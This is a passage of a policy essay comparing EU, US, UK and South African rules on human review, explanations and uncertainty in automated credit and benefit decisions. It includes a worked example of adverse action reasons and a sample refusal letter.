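### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses the people who operate and supervise a system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as one example, and an annex to the Act also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

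Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose. The company that supplies it (the provider) must state its accuracy and the measure used in the instructions. The Act does not name the measure, so a provider could report only an AUC. A bank whose system displays percentages would be wise to require calibration results in the purchase contract rather than wait for a regulator to do so.

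Article 13 is more useful to a reviewer. It requires the provider's instructions to help users interpret the output and to describe when the system becomes less accurate. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups. A provider that knows its model is unreliable for self-employed applicants should therefore say so in the instructions. But the instructions go to the bank, and nothing guarantees that the loan officer will see the warning when a self-employed person applies.

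Article 14 requires providers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias (a term the Act uses), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

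Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since a warning about it would not have shown the food assistance caseworkers which of their chatbot's suggestions were wrong. The duty to provide competence, authority and support could achieve more if regulators interpreted it to include time and access to evidence. The Act does not require an organisation to measure whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

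Article 86 of the AI Act gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on a system's output, not only fully automated ones, so a lender could owe an explanation even if a loan officer had examined the case thoroughly and Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. The Act does not specify whether the system's role includes how certain it was, but it would be odd to explain that role to an applicant without mentioning that the system had marked the case as doubtful.

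Lenders and agencies do not have to meet these duties for credit scoring and public benefits until 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed.

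A system already in use before the starting date comes under the duties only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. A bank could therefore keep using a scoring model from 2027 for many years without coming under the duties, though this will depend largely on whether retraining it on new loans counts as a significant change of design.

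A reviewer with real influence may take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but adding a reviewer does not free a lender from the Act. Legal 500 describes draft Commission guidelines under which a system can be high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems do.

### Plans to change Article 22

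The Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The dispute is about the word "necessary" in the exception for contracts. One can argue that automating a decision was not necessary if a loan officer could have assessed the application. The Commission wanted to make clear that the exception can apply even when a human could have made the decision.

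Member states first resisted the change. In February 2026 the German news site netzpolitik published a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, and reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* (2026) that it left the change out. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The idea was back by June. The explanatory part of the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) allows a company to fully automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

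The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It cannot start negotiating until Parliament has settled its own position (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). A draft by two of Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). So Article 22 has not changed, and both court rulings still apply.

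EDRi (2026) fears that the Commission's version would make automated decisions the default in lending and turn human intervention into a formality. The evidence on human review supports only part of this concern. Applicants would lose little if a lender removed officers who confirm every score, but they would lose more if it removed officers who phone them or ask for missing documents before refusing a loan. Applicants could still demand a human review afterwards, but this would help only those who know about the right and have time to use it. The change would affect benefit agencies less, because they usually automate under a specific law rather than a contract.

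### American refusal letters

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the lender must normally tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how to request them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

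The commentary also describes how a lender using a points system can find the reasons for a refusal. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The following example has a pass mark of 200.

| Factor | Average of those who just passed | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
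| Time in current job | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Existing debts | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Income | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Payment history | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 194 | 130 |

If the lender reports the two largest shortfalls, both applicants get the same letter, citing too little time in the current job and too much debt. Applicant A missed by 6 points and might pass after a few more months at work, while Applicant B missed by 70. The listed reasons cover what lowered each score but not how certain the prediction was, so neither applicant learns how close the decision was, how many people with their score repay, or how much data the lender had on people like them.

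The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit bureau's score to disclose the score, the range of possible scores, and the main factors that lowered it. American applicants get more than a list of reasons, but the score is not a probability, and the lender does not have to reveal its threshold.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023. Under the circulars, a lender may not omit the specific reasons because its model is too complicated to explain, and it may not pick the nearest item from a standard checklist if that is not the true reason. The CFPB has since withdrawn many guidance documents, including 67 in May 2025. If the circulars were withdrawn, lenders would still owe applicants specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute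 and Regulation B, but they would lose the regulator's reading of how the duty applies to machine learning.

The CFPB has also moved to narrow the law on discrimination. Under the principle of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing this principle from Regulation B. It issued a final rule in April 2026, which has been challenged in court. Even with a calibrated model, a lender can still turn away far more good customers in one group than in another. Without disparate impact, an applicant would have to show that the lender meant to treat the group differently, which is hard to do when the model was never given the protected characteristic. Mortgage applicants can also bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court accepted in 2015. The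 proposal did not change the notice requirement.

People on benefits have stronger procedural rights than people who apply for loans. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it cuts someone off. SNAP households normally get at least ten days' notice before their benefits fall or stop, and if they ask for a hearing in time, they can usually keep receiving the old amount while they wait. These rules don't require the agency to reveal how reliable its flag was, but a hearing before benefits are cut protects a family against a flag with 39 percent precision better than disclosing that figure would.

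Some states have adopted rules for automated decisions in general. Under California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow for such decisions from January 2027, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already governs, so many bank loans fall outside them. Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 under which refused applicants would also learn how much, and in what way, the system contributed to the decision, but postponed it the following year, before any lender had to comply.

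### Meaningful involvement in the UK and a grant in South Africa

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most such decisions, provided they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and let them obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so there is less freedom to automate decisions about disability benefits than about loans.

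The word "meaningful" excludes an employee who only presses a button, but the Act gives no way to measure it. The child benefit suspensions can therefore be read in two ways. The better view is that someone with no evidence to check a flag against cannot meaningfully disagree with it. One could also argue that HMRC's temporary staff were meaningfully involved because they looked at each case, even without the payroll check. A court would have to look at what the staff could see and change.

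In South Africa, the dispute was about what an automated check counted as income. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to unemployed adults with less than 624 rand of monthly income. The social security agency checks applications against government databases and bank records. If an applicant borrows 700 rand from a sister, the bank record correctly shows the deposit, but the system can count it as income and reject the application. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, so their appeals were decided on the same data.

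The campaigning organisations Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. The High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour in January 2025. It objected to how the checks counted money as income, to the restriction on evidence and to the requirement to apply online. The government then sought leave to appeal.

A confidence figure would have made little difference to the applicant with the helpful sister. The system could have correctly assigned 99 percent confidence to the money having arrived and still wrongly counted it as income. As with Robodebt, the applicant needed a correct definition of income and someone who would accept a letter explaining the payment.

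### How the rules treat uncertainty

| Rules | What they expect of the human role | What the applicant can get | What they require about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and the two rulings | Real influence, if the decision is not to count as automated | Their data, how the company used them, and probably their own score | Suitable statistical methods and a low risk of error, without a set test |
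| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Competence, authority and awareness of automation bias | An explanation of the system's role | Stated accuracy and known limits, addressed to the organisation using the system |
| US credit law | No reviewer required | Specific reasons, and any credit bureau score used | Nothing specific |
| US benefit law | A hearing on request, often before payments stop | Notice, reasons and a chance to give evidence | Nothing specific |
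| UK data protection law | "Meaningful" involvement, or safeguards afterwards | Information, and human intervention on request | No set measure |

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with how accurate a system is and who must be told. Suppliers must give this information to the bank, but a refused applicant has no express right to it. Applicants get the clearest reasons under American credit law, but the least information about uncertainty. For someone living on benefits, getting a hearing before payments stop probably matters more than either the reasons or the information about uncertainty, because it limits the harm from a wrong prediction even if nobody discloses how uncertain the prediction was.

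A lender can tell applicants more than the law demands. For the 6,000-euro loan, the bank could write: "We estimate your chance of repaying at 80 percent, and we require at least 90 percent. Of 400 earlier customers with your score, 320 repaid. If your monthly debt payments had been 270 euros lower, you would have reached 90 percent. We did not take your type of job contract into account. If it is permanent, please send us a copy and a loan officer will look at your application again." The applicant can then check the debts, see that the refusal does not mean the bank expects a default, and send the one document that might change the decision.
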